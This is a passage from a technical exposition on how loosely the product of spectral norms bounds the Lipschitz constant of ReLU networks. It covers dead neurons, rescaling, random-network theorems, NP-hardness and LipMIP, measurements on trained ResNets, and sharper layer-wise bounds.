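The earlier network with alternating output weights, from Kuang and colleagues, has only four hidden neurons in its smallest interesting version:

f(x) = −ReLU(x + b_1) + ReLU(x + b_2) − ReLU(x + b_3) + ReLU(x + b_4).

The product bound is 4 for any biases. Neuron i, with bias b_i, is active when x > −b_i. As x increases, the neurons switch on one after another, and each adds 1 or −1 to the slope.

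| Biases b_1, b_2, b_3, b_4 | Slopes from left to right | True constant | M | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0, −1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, −2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In the last row, the two neurons with negative signs switch on at x = −1 and the two with positive signs at x = 1, so only the negative ones are active between those points. No choice of biases gives a Lipschitz constant above 2, because at most two of the four neurons have the same sign. This misalignment makes the product bound loose by at least a factor of 2 whatever the biases are, and any further looseness depends on them.

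Any bound computed from the weights alone must be at least 2 to hold for the last row of the table, so it is also at least 2 for the first row, where the function is constant. Kuang and colleagues make the same point about more elaborate bounds, based on semidefinite programming, that also don't use the biases. With d hidden neurons, such a bound can overestimate the Lipschitz constant in proportion to d at each layer, so the overestimate can grow exponentially with depth.

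The effect also occurs with other activations. Kuang and colleagues pair up neurons that compute tanh(x) − tanh(x + t), where t is the bias of the second neuron. With m such pairs, the product bound is 2m. The output is constant for t = 0, and for t = 1 its slope at x = 0 is 0.58m. With sine activations, changing the biases can make an exact bound useless. A sum of 2d terms sin(x + b_i) has a product bound of 2d. If all the biases are 0, the slope at x = 0 is exactly 2d. If they alternate between 0 and π, neighbouring terms cancel and the output is always 0.

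For random top singular vectors, 1/π is the largest factor that any choice of biases can give. With zero biases and a first matrix dominated by its top singular value, neuron i is active when u_i has the same sign as the input's component along the top right singular vector. The active neurons don't depend on the signs of w_i, so the positive and negative products u_i w_i nearly cancel. The factor is then typically about 1/√(2n), which for n = 100 neurons is 0.07 instead of 0.32.

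### Dead neurons

A neuron is dead if its pre-activation is never positive, whatever the input. It contributes nothing to the output, and training without regularisation cannot revive it because its gradient is always zero. In the example from Kuang and colleagues that reached a tightness ratio of 0 at layer 2,

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y),

the second neuron is dead, so the true constant is 0 although the product bound is 1,000,000.

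Any positive bias on the second neuron, however small, makes the product bound exact. For example, let z = ReLU(1 − 1000y). The output is 1 for x ≤ 0, falls to 0 as x goes from 0 to 0.000001, and stays at 0 for larger x. The slope in that interval is −1,000,000, so two inputs there have outputs a million times as far apart as the inputs are, which matches the product bound. The bound is reached only in that interval, because the output is constant on either side.

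Kuang and colleagues describe a related arrangement deeper in a network, a scaled neuron

α ReLU(c − ReLU(t − a)),

where t is a feature from the layer before, α is a large weight such as a million, and c > 0. The output changes with t only while t lies between a and a + c, and there it has slope −α. So the Lipschitz constant depends on whether any input brings t into that interval, and finding out requires an analysis of all the earlier layers.

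One dead neuron can also make the product bound very loose, even when the bound would be tight without it. Let W_1 be the 2-by-2 identity matrix and let W_2 have rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1000, −1000), with zero biases. The third neuron in layer 2 is dead because its inputs are non-negative and its weights are negative. The features at layer 2 are therefore (ReLU(p), ReLU(q), 0), and the true constant is 1. But W_2 has norm √2,000,001 ≈ 1,414, so the product bound is also about 1,414. Deleting the third neuron would lower the bound to 1 without changing any feature distances. SeqLip has the same problem, because it includes the pattern in which every neuron in layer 1 is active and doesn't check whether the third neuron in layer 2 can be active.

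A first-layer neuron with nonzero weights is never dead if every input vector is allowed, because its pre-activation is a non-constant affine function of x, so it is positive for some x. Dead neurons with nonzero weights can therefore occur only from the second layer on, where the inputs are non-negative.

### Rescaling the same function

For any positive number λ, ReLU(λt) = λ ReLU(t). So if we multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and divide its outgoing weights by λ, the neuron's feature changes by a factor of λ, but the features in later layers and the network's output stay the same.

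Rescaling a hidden neuron can greatly change the product bound without changing the network's function. For example, let W_1 and W_2 both be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, with zero biases. The product bound is 1, which is exact. Multiplying the first hidden neuron's incoming weights by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 gives W_1 = diag(1000, 1) and W_2 = diag(0.001, 1). The norms are now 1,000 and 1, so the bound is 1,000, although the function is still 1-Lipschitz.

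The factors λ and 1/λ don't cancel because a spectral norm measures only a matrix's largest stretch. If r is the neuron's row of incoming weights, the first matrix has norm at least λ‖r‖ after rescaling. The second matrix still contains the unchanged outgoing weights c of another neuron in the layer, so its norm is at least ‖c‖. The product is therefore at least λ‖r‖‖c‖, which grows without limit as λ increases if r and c are nonzero. Kuang and colleagues conclude that any ReLU network has an equivalent one with an arbitrarily large product bound. A layer with a single neuron is an exception because λ and 1/λ then cancel exactly.

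In the network for |x|, rescaling one of the two neurons by λ turns the product bound into

√(λ² + 1) √(1/λ² + 1) = λ + 1/λ.

The bound is smallest at λ = 1, where it equals 2, and at λ = 10 it is 10.1. M is 1 for every λ, because the diagonal scaling matrix commutes with the pattern matrix D_1 and cancels with its inverse on the other side. Searching over the scalings of all the neurons can therefore remove this source of looseness without changing the function, but it cannot bring the bound below M.

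Sanyal and colleagues remark that scaling up all the weights of a network can greatly increase the Lipschitz bound without changing the predicted classes. In a network without biases, this raises the true constant by the same factor, so the bound becomes no looser relative to it.

Ill-conditioned weight matrices also loosen the bound when one layer stretches a direction that a later layer shrinks back, because the stretch increases the bound but not the network's Lipschitz constant.

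### Slack that no rewriting removes

For some functions, no choice of weights makes the bound exact. One example is |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1. Suppose a ReLU network computes |x| and has a product bound of 1. The inputs 0 and t are |t| apart and so are their outputs, so every such pair attains the bound. Each first-layer pre-activation must then be constant or non-negative on the segment from 0 to t, for every positive and negative t. But a non-constant affine function of x is negative far enough out in one direction. All the first-layer weights must therefore be 0, which makes the output constant and contradicts the assumption that the network computes |x|.

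With one hidden layer, the product bound for |x| is at least 2. Let a_i be the weight into neuron i and w_i the weight out of it. For large positive x, only neurons with a_i > 0 contribute to the slope, so their products w_i a_i add up to 1. For large negative x, only neurons with a_i < 0 contribute, and their products add up to −1. The absolute values of all the products therefore sum to at least 2, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the product of the norms of the two weight vectors is also at least 2.

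Huster and colleagues prove a lower limit on the product bound that holds at any depth when the largest absolute entry measures distances, so that the largest absolute row sum replaces the spectral norm. Their proof uses the intrinsic variability of the slope, which is the sum of the absolute changes in slope plus the absolute slopes at the two ends. A ReLU cannot increase this quantity, and a linear layer multiplies it by at most the layer's norm. It starts at 2 for the input, so a network with product bound k has a variability of at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the variability is 4 and k ≥ 2. A zigzag with slopes 1 and −1 and m corners has variability 2m + 2, so its product bound is at least m + 1, or 100 for 99 corners, although its true constant is 1.

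The paper extends the limit to spectral norms on the ground that a spectral norm never exceeds the largest row sum. That isn't true in general, since the column (1, 1) has norm 1.41 and its largest row sum is 1. A second hidden layer can in fact bring the Euclidean bound for |x| below 2. Take zero biases and

W_1 = the column (1, −1), W_2 with rows (√2, √2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), W_3 = (0.566, 0.2, 0.2).

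The first neuron in the second hidden layer computes √2 |x|. Of the other two, one outputs |x| and the other outputs 0. The network's output is therefore 0.8|x| + 0.2|x| = |x|. The columns of W_2 are perpendicular and have length 2, so its norm is 2. The norms of the three weight matrices are 1.414, 2 and 0.632, and their product is 1.789.

### Weights, biases or the way the function is written

The table gives the three quantities for six of the networks above. Changing the biases can raise the true constant up to M. Rescaling hidden neurons can change only P.

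| Network | True constant | M | P | Source of the slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 1), then diag(1, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 | weights |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 1 | 1 | 2 | weights |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 1 | 2 | 2 | biases |
| Four neurons, equal biases | 0 | 2 | 4 | weights and biases |
| ReLU(1000x), then ReLU(−1000y) | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | biases |
| \|x\| with one neuron rescaled by 10 | 1 | 1 | 10.1 | scaling, then weights |

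Misalignment depends only on the weights, so a formula that uses the full weight matrices can account for it. Whether neurons are dead or never active together also depends on the biases, so no formula that omits the biases can account for these effects. Rescaling changes the weights but not the function. In the last row, rescaling accounts for the excess over 2, and the remaining factor of 2 comes from the original misalignment.

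## How large the gap is in random and trained networks

In a wide ReLU network with random weights, the product bound exceeds the true Lipschitz constant by a factor that grows exponentially with depth, and theorems establish this at every layer. No comparable theorem covers networks after ordinary training, so researchers compare the product bound with the largest stretch they can find among sampled inputs. For one 50-layer image classifier, the bound is about 40 orders of magnitude larger than that stretch.

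### One random layer

He initialisation, a common starting point for training ReLU networks, sets every bias to 0 and draws every weight independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. Suppose the layer also has n neurons and n is large.

For a fixed vector v, each of the n entries of Wv is Gaussian with variance 2‖v‖²/n, so ‖Wv‖ is close to √2 ‖v‖. A large square Gaussian matrix whose entries have standard deviation σ has a spectral norm close to 2σ√n, which for these weights is 2√2 ≈ 2.83, twice the factor of √2 for a fixed vector.

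The ReLU cancels the factor √2. Let v be a perturbation of an input x, small enough that no neuron switches on or off. A neuron with weight row w passes on the change w·v if w·x is positive, and otherwise passes on nothing. The rows w and −w are equally likely, and they give the same (w·v)² but opposite signs of w·x. So the neuron is active with probability 1/2 whatever the size of (w·v)², and the expected squared length of the change in the features is

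n × 1/2 × 2‖v‖²/n = ‖v‖².

A fixed small perturbation therefore keeps its length in the mean square. The layer's norm is 2.83 times this typical stretch. A factor of 2 arises because the norm measures the stretch in the direction that W stretches most, and a factor of √2 because it doesn't account for the neurons that the ReLU switches off. The same argument applies to each later layer, with the features of x in place of x. Over ten layers the two factors grow to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and (√2)¹⁰ = 32, which multiply to give the product bound of 32,768.

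Each layer multiplies a perturbation's squared length by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n, where n is the number of neurons per layer. With 1,000 neurons per layer, the length after ten layers is usually within about 11% of its starting value. With 100 neurons per layer and 50 layers, the median length falls to about 0.53 of its starting value, but the mean squared length stays the same because a few perturbations grow a great deal.

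*Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025, revised October 2026) proves a version of this for finite networks. If the L hidden layers have width N, and N is at least a constant times L² ln(eL), then a fixed perturbation is between 1/2 and 2.72 times its original length at any given layer, except with probability at most exp(−cN/L²) for some constant c.

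### Every direction at one input

The true Lipschitz constant is at least the norm of the Jacobian at any one input. This norm is hard to analyse because the weights determine which neurons are active. Dirksen and colleagues extend an older lemma to show that, at a fixed input, the norm has the same distribution as if independent coin flips determined which neurons are active. The Jacobian then behaves like a product of independent Gaussian matrices, each with about half its rows deleted.

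The theory of large random matrices gives the norm of such a product. For k layers with n inputs and n neurons each, the squared norm approaches, as n grows, the smallest value of

(1 + z)ᵏ (2 + z) / z over all z > 0.

For k = 1 the minimum is at z = √2, and the norm is 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. For large k the norm is close to 2.33√k.

| Layers | Mean-square stretch of a fixed perturbation | Jacobian norm at a fixed input | Product bound |
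|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.41 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.33 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.22 | 181 |
| 10 | 1 | 7.38 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 1 | 10.4 | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| 50 | 1 | 16.5 | 3.8 × 10²² |

The Jacobian norm grows like the square root of the depth, while the product bound grows exponentially. The gap arises because the top singular directions of random layers are unrelated, so no perturbation grows by the full factor of 2.83 at every layer.

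The true constant lies between the last two columns, because the Jacobian norm is larger at some inputs than at a fixed input. For example, the Jacobian of a single square layer almost surely reaches the weight matrix's full norm of 2.83 at some input, compared with 2.41 at a fixed one. For deeper networks, the question is how much larger the Jacobian norm can get when we search over all inputs.

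### Every input: a union over activation patterns

Nguyen and colleagues answer this by counting activation patterns, because inputs with the same pattern have the same Jacobian.

A layer of 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹ conceivable activation patterns, but if its input has 10 dimensions, at most about 2 × 10²⁶ of them occur. This follows from the general upper bound of (eN/(d + 1))^(L(d+1)) patterns for L layers of N neurons and d inputs.

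For a single activation pattern, the Jacobian is a product of Gaussian matrices with some rows deleted, and its norm is very unlikely to be far above its usual size. The proof applies a Gaussian tail estimate to each direction in a finite set, chosen so that every other direction is close to one of them.

The last step is a union bound. The probability that any pattern has too large a norm is at most the number of patterns times the probability for a single pattern. For example, if a quantity exceeds its usual size by 12 standard deviations with probability below exp(−72) ≈ 5 × 10⁻³², the probability that this happens for any of 2 × 10²⁶ patterns is at most about one in 100,000. The threshold only needs to grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of patterns.

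The resulting theorem covers networks without biases. Let n_0, ..., n_k be the widths, starting with the input, and let the weights in layer l have variance β_l². With probability approaching 1 as the widths grow, the squared Lipschitz constant of the map from the input to the pre-activations of layer k is at most a constant times

(n_0 n_1 ... n_k / smallest width) × (ln n_1 ... ln n_(k−1)) × (β_1² ... β_k²).

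The constant may depend on the depth. The ReLU doesn't increase distances, so the same bound holds for the feature map h_k. By comparison, the norm of layer l is of order β_l √max(n_(l−1), n_l).

When all widths are equal, the theorem's bound is slightly worse than the product of norms because of its logarithmic factors. The theorem improves on the product when wide and narrow layers alternate. For example, with a 10,000-dimensional input and six layers of widths 10, 10,000, 10, 10,000, 10 and 10,000, the product of norms is 10¹² and the theorem gives about 3.2 × 10¹⁰, apart from constants and the factors β_l.

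The gap comes from the layers that map 10,000 features to 10. The weight matrix of such a layer has a norm of about 100β, but it stretches only a few directions that much. Its input features come from a preceding layer of width 10, so within one activation pattern they vary in at most 10 dimensions, which random weights stretch by only about 6β.

### Networks much wider than their input

Most image classifiers and many theoretical models have hidden layers that are wide compared with the number of directions in which the input varies. Suppose the input has d dimensions, each of the L hidden layers has N neurons and weight variance 2/N, and a final layer with standard Gaussian weights outputs one number. Dividing the weight variance by a layer's number of neurons instead of its number of inputs changes only the scale of the first and last layers.

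In a random network with one hidden layer, the norms of the two weight matrices are close to √2 (1 + √(d/N)) and √N, so the product bound is about √2 (√N + √d). The true Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with the width N. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* proves that it is between √d/(4√2) and a constant times √d, with high probability and for any distribution of the biases.

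For d = 100, the gradient at a typical input has length about 10, whatever the width. The product bound is about 59 for 1,000 neurons, 156 for 10,000 and 1,430 for a million, so it loosens roughly in proportion to √N as the layer widens. The output weights have a large norm only because there are many of them. Near any given input, the features can change in at most d directions, and most of a random output weight vector lies outside the space those directions span.

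With more hidden layers, the paper's upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant is a constant times

(2√2)^L √L √(ln(eN/(d + 1))) √d.

The lower bound is √d/4 when the biases are symmetric and N is at least a constant times dL². At a fixed depth, the upper and lower bounds match up to the square root of a logarithm of the width, so the product bound's factor of √N is spurious in deep networks too. The theorem does not settle the effect of depth, because its upper bound contains the factor (2√2)^L, the same exponential as in the product of norms.

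Dirksen and colleagues close that gap for networks without biases. If N is at least a constant times dL⁶ ln(eL), the true constant is between two fixed multiples of

√(d ln(eL)).

Going from 1 hidden layer to 100 multiplies this expression by 2.4. It multiplies the product bound by about 5 × 10⁴⁴.

The logarithm comes from the number of different gradients in the network. Two inputs on the unit sphere can have clearly different gradients when they are only about 1/L apart, and roughly L^d points fit on the sphere at that spacing. Each point is another chance for the output weights to align with the change in the features. The maximum of L^d Gaussian variables that are not too strongly correlated is of order √(d ln L).

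| Bound on the output's Lipschitz constant | Size, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | √N (2√2)^L |
| Upper bound in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* | √(dL ln(N/d)) (2√2)^L |
| Dirksen and colleagues, random biases, upper bound | √d (√L + √(ln N)) |
| Dirksen and colleagues, no biases, upper and lower bound | √(d ln(eL)) |

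The third row holds for independent biases from a fixed symmetric distribution with a bounded density and thin tails, such as a Gaussian. The proof uses the product bound to find a distance from the origin beyond which the biases hardly matter. Each weight matrix has norm below 3, so the effect of the biases at most triples at every layer, which gives a distance proportional to 3^L. This estimate is crude, but it weakens the final bound only slightly, because the distance enters that bound only through the square root of its logarithm, which is of order √L.

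Removing the biases from a ReLU network cannot increase its Lipschitz constant. If f is the network and f_0 is the same network without biases, then f(tx)/t approaches f_0(x) as t grows. Any Lipschitz constant valid for f is also valid for f(tx)/t, and hence for f_0. So the lower bound √(d ln(eL)) for random networks holds for any biases.

The results extend to other ways of measuring the input change. If every input value may change by a limited amount, the Lipschitz constant is of order d √(ln(eL)), which is √d times the Euclidean one. Converting a Euclidean bound to this setting also multiplies it by √d, so for random networks the conversion loosens the bound by at most a constant factor.

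#### The gap at each hidden layer

The same paper bounds the feature maps themselves. For networks without biases, if N is at least a constant times

L² d ln(N/d) (L + ln(N/d)),

then with high probability every feature map h_1, ..., h_L has a Lipschitz constant below one fixed number C, independent of the depth and the width.

The proof places a fine grid of points on the unit sphere. The sphere is enough because, without biases, the Jacobian is the same at x and at any positive multiple of x. The coin-flip argument bounds the Jacobian at each grid point. The remaining step is to show that the Jacobian changes little between an input x and the nearest grid point y.

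The difference between the two Jacobians is a sum with one term per layer. The term for layer j is the product of the Jacobian of the layers before j at x, the weight matrix W_j, the change in the activation pattern of layer j, and the Jacobian of the layers after j at y. Each neuron in the first layer divides the sphere along a random hyperplane, and only a small fraction of these hyperplanes separate two nearby points. Similar estimates hold deeper in the network. Few neurons change state between x and y, so each term is at most a constant divided by L, and the L terms therefore add up to at most a constant.

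In this regime the first layer's norm is close to √2 and each later layer's is close to 2√2. The product bound is therefore about 8 × √2 ≈ 11.3 at layer 3 and 16,384 at layer 10. The true constant at layer 10 is between 1/2 and C, so the tightness ratio is at most C/16,384. This limit falls by a factor of about 2.83 with each additional layer.

These theorems apply only to very wide networks. For 100 inputs and ten hidden layers, the condition for the feature maps requires a width of about 2 million times an unspecified constant, and the matching bounds for the output require more than 300 million times another unspecified constant. The theorems do not cover the square networks in the table of Jacobian norms, whose input dimension equals their width. For those networks, the calculation gives only the lower end of the bracket. The theorems also apply only to networks before training. Dirksen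 and colleagues leave extending their method to trained ReLU networks for future work. They cite a conference paper that covers trained networks, but only those with smooth activations and weights that stay very close to their starting values.

### Why the true constant of a trained network is hard to compute

Virmaux and Scaman proved that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for every network would also solve a large class of problems with no known fast method. A reduction from one of these problems, max-cut, shows why the computation is hard. In max-cut, the task is to split the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

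Any connected graph defines a ReLU network with one input per edge, one hidden neuron per point and no biases. Each edge has an arbitrary direction, and the weight from an edge to a neuron is 1 if the edge starts at that point, −1 if it ends there and 0 otherwise. The output is the sum of the hidden neurons. If S is the set of active neurons, the gradient is the sum of their weight rows. Its entry for an edge is 1 − 1 = 0 if both ends are in S, 1 or −1 if only one end is, and 0 if neither is. The squared length of the gradient is therefore the number of edges between S and the other points.

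The pre-activations always add up to 0, and otherwise they can take any values. Every set S therefore occurs, except the set of all points, which cuts no edges anyway. The squared Lipschitz constant of the network is exactly the size of the largest cut. For a triangle the network is

ReLU(p − r) + ReLU(q − p) + ReLU(r − q),

which equals the largest of p, q and r minus the smallest. The best cut of a triangle has two edges, so the Lipschitz constant is √2 ≈ 1.41. The product bound is √3 × √3 = 3. It took no effort to compute, but it reveals nothing about the cut.

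This reduction doesn't rule out a good approximation of the Lipschitz constant, because fast algorithms can approximate the largest cut well. Jordan and Dimakis proved an approximation limit that does, but only for the 1-norm and the max norm.

#### LipMIP: an exact method

Jordan and Dimakis also give an algorithm, LipMIP, that computes the local constant exactly on a bounded region such as a box. It does this by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

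Each neuron gets a switch a that is 0 or 1. Suppose the neuron's pre-activation t lies between l < 0 and u > 0 over the whole region, and let y be its output. The constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ u a, y ≤ t − l(1 − a).

When a = 1, the constraints force y = t and t ≥ 0. When a = 0, they force y = 0 and t ≤ 0. The slope of the network is a sum of products of weights and switches, and similar linear constraints can express the product of a switch and a bounded number. The program then maximises the size of the slope, which must be measured in the 1-norm or max norm to keep the problem linear.

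A network with one input illustrates the search:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.1) − ReLU(−x − 0.1), for x between −1 and 1.

The network's slope is a_1 + a_2, where the switches a_1 and a_2 are each 0 or 1. The true Lipschitz constant is 1 and the product bound is 2. A solver first lets the switches take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then allow both to be 0.909 at x = 0, which gives an upper bound of 1.818. The solver then splits the problem on a_1. If a_1 = 0, the slope is at most 1. If a_1 = 1, then x is at least 0.1, so a_2 must be 0 and the slope is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the solver returns 1.

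If the solver stops early, the largest bound among the unsettled cases is still a valid upper bound, such as 1.818 after the first step. But in the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every neuron whose state the region does not already determine. Jordan and Dimakis therefore ran LipMIP on small networks and used the exact answers to measure the error of faster estimators and the effect of regularised training.

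Neurons that switch at exactly the same point cause the same error here as in the chain rule. Without the shifts of 0.1, the program returns 2 instead of 1.

### Measurements on trained networks

For networks of practical size, researchers can only bound the true Lipschitz constant from above and below. The upper bound is the product of norms. For the lower bound, Khromov and Singh take the largest norm of the output's Jacobian over the training inputs. They prefer this to comparing pairs of inputs, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of samples and the resulting bounds are lower.

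A toy problem shows where the true value lies within such a bracket. The inputs are points in a square with sides of length 10, in three classes that lie close enough for some training points to fall in another class's region. A ReLU network that classified every training point correctly gave these values:

| Estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest Jacobian norm at the training points | 135.8 |
| Largest Jacobian norm at a million points across the square | 144.2 |
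| Product bound | 389.1 |

The largest slope at the training points is only 6% below the densely sampled value, while the product bound is 2.7 times the densely sampled value. The function is steepest near the boundaries between classes. Training points also lie there, which explains why such a small set of points gives nearly the largest slope.

A million points fill this square at a spacing of about 0.01, but no sample can fill the input space of an image classifier. Khromov and Singh trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with inputs of 150,528 dimensions. They sampled 200,000 images and averaged over three training runs. The product bound exceeded the largest Jacobian norm by about 40 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 6.3 per layer if spread evenly over 50 layers.

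Even the lower end takes a lot of computation. One Jacobian of this network has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and using all 1.2 million training images would take almost as much computation as training the network.

To test whether they had missed steeper places, they took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms for a smaller network, ResNet-18, and evaluated a million random mixtures of them. The norms rose by less than a factor of 2, which is good evidence that they had not missed much steeper places among inputs that resemble photographs or blends of them. The product bound covers every input, and nobody knows how steep the network is at inputs unlike these. Part of the gap of 40 orders of magnitude may therefore be a real difference between the network's maximum steepness over all inputs and its maximum near the data, but random networks suggest that most of the gap is slack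 in the bound.

#### How the two ends move during training

Both ends of the bracket rise as a network trains. For fully connected networks on MNIST-1D, a small set of one-dimensional signals, Khromov and Singh report these increases from the start of training to the end:

| Width of the hidden layer | Largest Jacobian norm | Product bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63-fold | 66-fold |
| 65,536 | 40-fold | 10-fold |

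The gap between the upper and lower bounds grew in absolute terms during training, but their ratio hardly changed at width 256 and shrank by a factor of 4 at width 65,536. Training thus didn't make the product bound relatively looser in either network. The increase isn't specific to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards ever larger outputs, since a squared-error loss produced similar behaviour.

They also trained networks of increasing width and found double descent in both the lower and upper bounds: each peaks when the network is just large enough to fit its training data, then falls again for wider networks. The product bound can therefore follow a trend correctly even when its value is far from the true one.

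#### Why a sampled value certifies nothing

Sampling can only show that the Lipschitz constant is at least a certain size, but a guarantee against small perturbations needs an upper bound.

The network with a small positive bias from the discussion of dead neurons,

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(1 − 1000y),

reaches its true constant of 1,000,000 only for x between 0 and 0.000001. Draw a million inputs at random between −5 and 5. The chance that at least one of them lands in that interval is about 9.5%. In the other 90.5% of cases, every sampled slope is 0, and a certificate built on the sample would declare the output immune to any perturbation. For x = 0, where z is 1, a perturbation of one millionth is enough to change it to 0.

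Judging by the mixtures of images, trained image classifiers probably contain nothing so extreme near their data. But a certificate has to rule out such a spot, which the product bound can do and sampling cannot.

#### Hidden layers of trained networks

Khromov and Singh's 2023 measurements concern the network's output, but they also give a lower bound on the tightness ratio at the hidden layers, because the ratio never rises with depth. In the toy problem the ratio at the output is at least 144.2/389.1 ≈ 0.37, so it is at least 0.37 at every hidden layer too. For ResNet-50 the same reasoning gives a lower bound of about 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to be useful, and we can't tell from it whether the slack accumulates evenly or in a few blocks. Finding out would require the same sampling at each layer. Power iteration can compute the norm of a hidden layer's Jacobian at a given image without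 writing the matrix down, so each image takes a moderate amount of computation, but the sampling would again give only a lower bound.

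## Sharper bounds that still work layer by layer

The product bound passes only the maximum length of the feature difference from one layer to the next. It keeps no information about direction, so the next factor must allow for a difference in the direction that the next matrix stretches most. Sharper bounds keep more information by passing on a scale for each neuron, a product of several matrices, or a matrix that limits the difference separately in every direction. All of these bounds use the weights and ignore the biases, so none can fall below M, the largest true Lipschitz constant the network can have with the same weights and any choice of biases.

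### Rescaling the neurons

Rescaling hidden neurons changes the product bound but not the function, so the best scaling gives a better bound at no risk. If T_1, ..., T_(K-1) are diagonal matrices that contain the positive scales of the hidden layers, the bound is the smallest value of

‖W_K T_(K-1)⁻¹‖ ... ‖T_2 W_2 T_1⁻¹‖ ‖T_1 W_1‖.

When we bound the features at layer k, we can rescale only the layers before k, because rescaling layer k would change the features.

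In network B, with matrices diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 3), halving the first hidden neuron gives diag(1, 1) and diag(2, 3). The product of the norms falls from 6 to 3, which is the true constant. Rescaling also works for the three matrices diag(2, 1), diag(1, 1) and diag(1, 2), for which SeqLip gave 4. Halving the first neuron in both hidden layers changes the norms to 1, 1 and 2, whose product is the true constant, 2.

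Rescaling can't improve the bound for |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), because no network with one hidden layer computes |x| with a product bound below 2, twice the true constant. The bound is loose because the two neurons' contributions have opposite signs, which positive rescaling doesn't change.

The optimised product is also valid for activations such as tanh, even though rescaling a tanh neuron changes the function. Kuang and colleagues show this using the Jacobian, where the activation's slopes form a diagonal matrix. This matrix commutes with the diagonal scales, so the scales cancel whatever the activation is. The only condition on the activation is that its slopes have size at most 1.

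### Keeping neighbouring matrices together

Signs survive if the bound includes the norm of the matrix product W_2 W_1 as well as the two separate norms. For two weight matrices, the Jacobian is W_2 D W_1, where D is the activation pattern. Write D = (I + Z)/2, where Z has 1 on its diagonal for each active neuron and −1 for each inactive one. Then W_2 D W_1 is the average of W_2 W_1 and W_2 Z W_1, so its norm is at most

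(‖W_2 W_1‖ + ‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖) / 2.

Combettes and Pesquet introduced this bound for Euclidean distance. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Pintore and Després, 2024) simplifies the proof and extends it to other norms. For |x|, the matrix product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the bound is (0 + 2)/2 = 1, which is exact. For network B, the bound is (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5, worse than the 3 that rescaling achieves.

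With K weight matrices, the same expansion gives a bound that is the average of 2^(K−1) terms, one for each way of cutting the chain into runs of consecutive matrices. No term exceeds the product of the K matrices' norms, so the average doesn't either. Grouping the terms by the position of their last cut avoids computing exponentially many terms. It requires only one norm per run, or 1,275 norms for 50 matrices.

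For distances in the 1-norm or the max norm, Pintore and Després improve the bound further by multiplying matrices of absolute values. Let |W| be W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The norm of |W_2| |W_1| is a valid bound and never exceeds the product of the norms of W_2 and W_1. Averaging it with the norm of W_2 W_1, and doing the same for longer chains, gives a bound at least as good as either method alone. This combined bound was exact on one test network with a known Lipschitz constant. The guarantee doesn't hold for Euclidean distance, because taking absolute values can increase a spectral norm. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) has spectral norm 1.41, which rises to 2 when its entries are replaced by their absolute values.

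### A matrix in place of a length

A matrix-valued bound can capture both unequal scales and cancelling signs. Let d_k = h_k(x) − h_k(x') be the feature difference at layer k, written as a column. The aim is to find symmetric matrices M_0 = I, M_1, M_2, ..., all with positive eigenvalues, such that

d_kᵀ M_k d_k ≤ d_(k-1)ᵀ M_(k-1) d_(k-1)

for every pair of inputs. These matrices have a subscript, unlike the number M.

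The derivation starts from the inner-product property of the ReLU, which holds in each coordinate. If v = W_k d_(k-1) is the change in the pre-activations and r_i is an entry of d_k, then r_i² ≤ r_i v_i. Multiply each of these inequalities by a number λ_i ≥ 0 and add them up. With the λ_i on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, the sum is

d_kᵀ Λ d_k ≤ d_kᵀ Λ W_k d_(k-1).

The right-hand side mixes the differences before and after the layer. To separate them, use the inequality

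aᵀb ≤ aᵀ M_(k-1) a + ¼ bᵀ M_(k-1)⁻¹ b,

which follows from expanding a square. Put a = d_(k-1) and b = W_kᵀ Λ d_k, and move the last term to the left. The result is the inequality we wanted, with

M_k = Λ − ¼ Λ W_k M_(k-1)⁻¹ W_kᵀ Λ.

Any non-negative diagonal Λ is allowed as long as M_k has only positive eigenvalues. The inequalities for successive layers then telescope:

d_kᵀ M_k d_k ≤ d_(k-1)ᵀ M_(k-1) d_(k-1) ≤ ... ≤ ‖x − x'‖².

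So for two inputs one unit apart, the feature difference at layer k lies inside the ellipsoid of vectors d with dᵀ M_k d ≤ 1. The product bound gives only a ball of radius P_k. The distance after the next layer is at most ‖x − x'‖ times the square root of the largest eigenvalue of

W_(k+1) M_k⁻¹ W_(k+1)ᵀ.

This holds with or without a ReLU on that next layer, since the ReLU never increases a distance.

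*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* points out that this scheme recovers the product bound when Λ is a multiple of the identity at each layer, Λ = (2/P_k²) I in the notation here. Setting Λ = (2/Q_k²) T_k² instead, where Q_k is the product of the rescaled norms up to layer k, recovers the rescaled product. The bound from the best choice of Λ at every layer is therefore never worse than the bound from the best rescaling.

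### Small networks by hand

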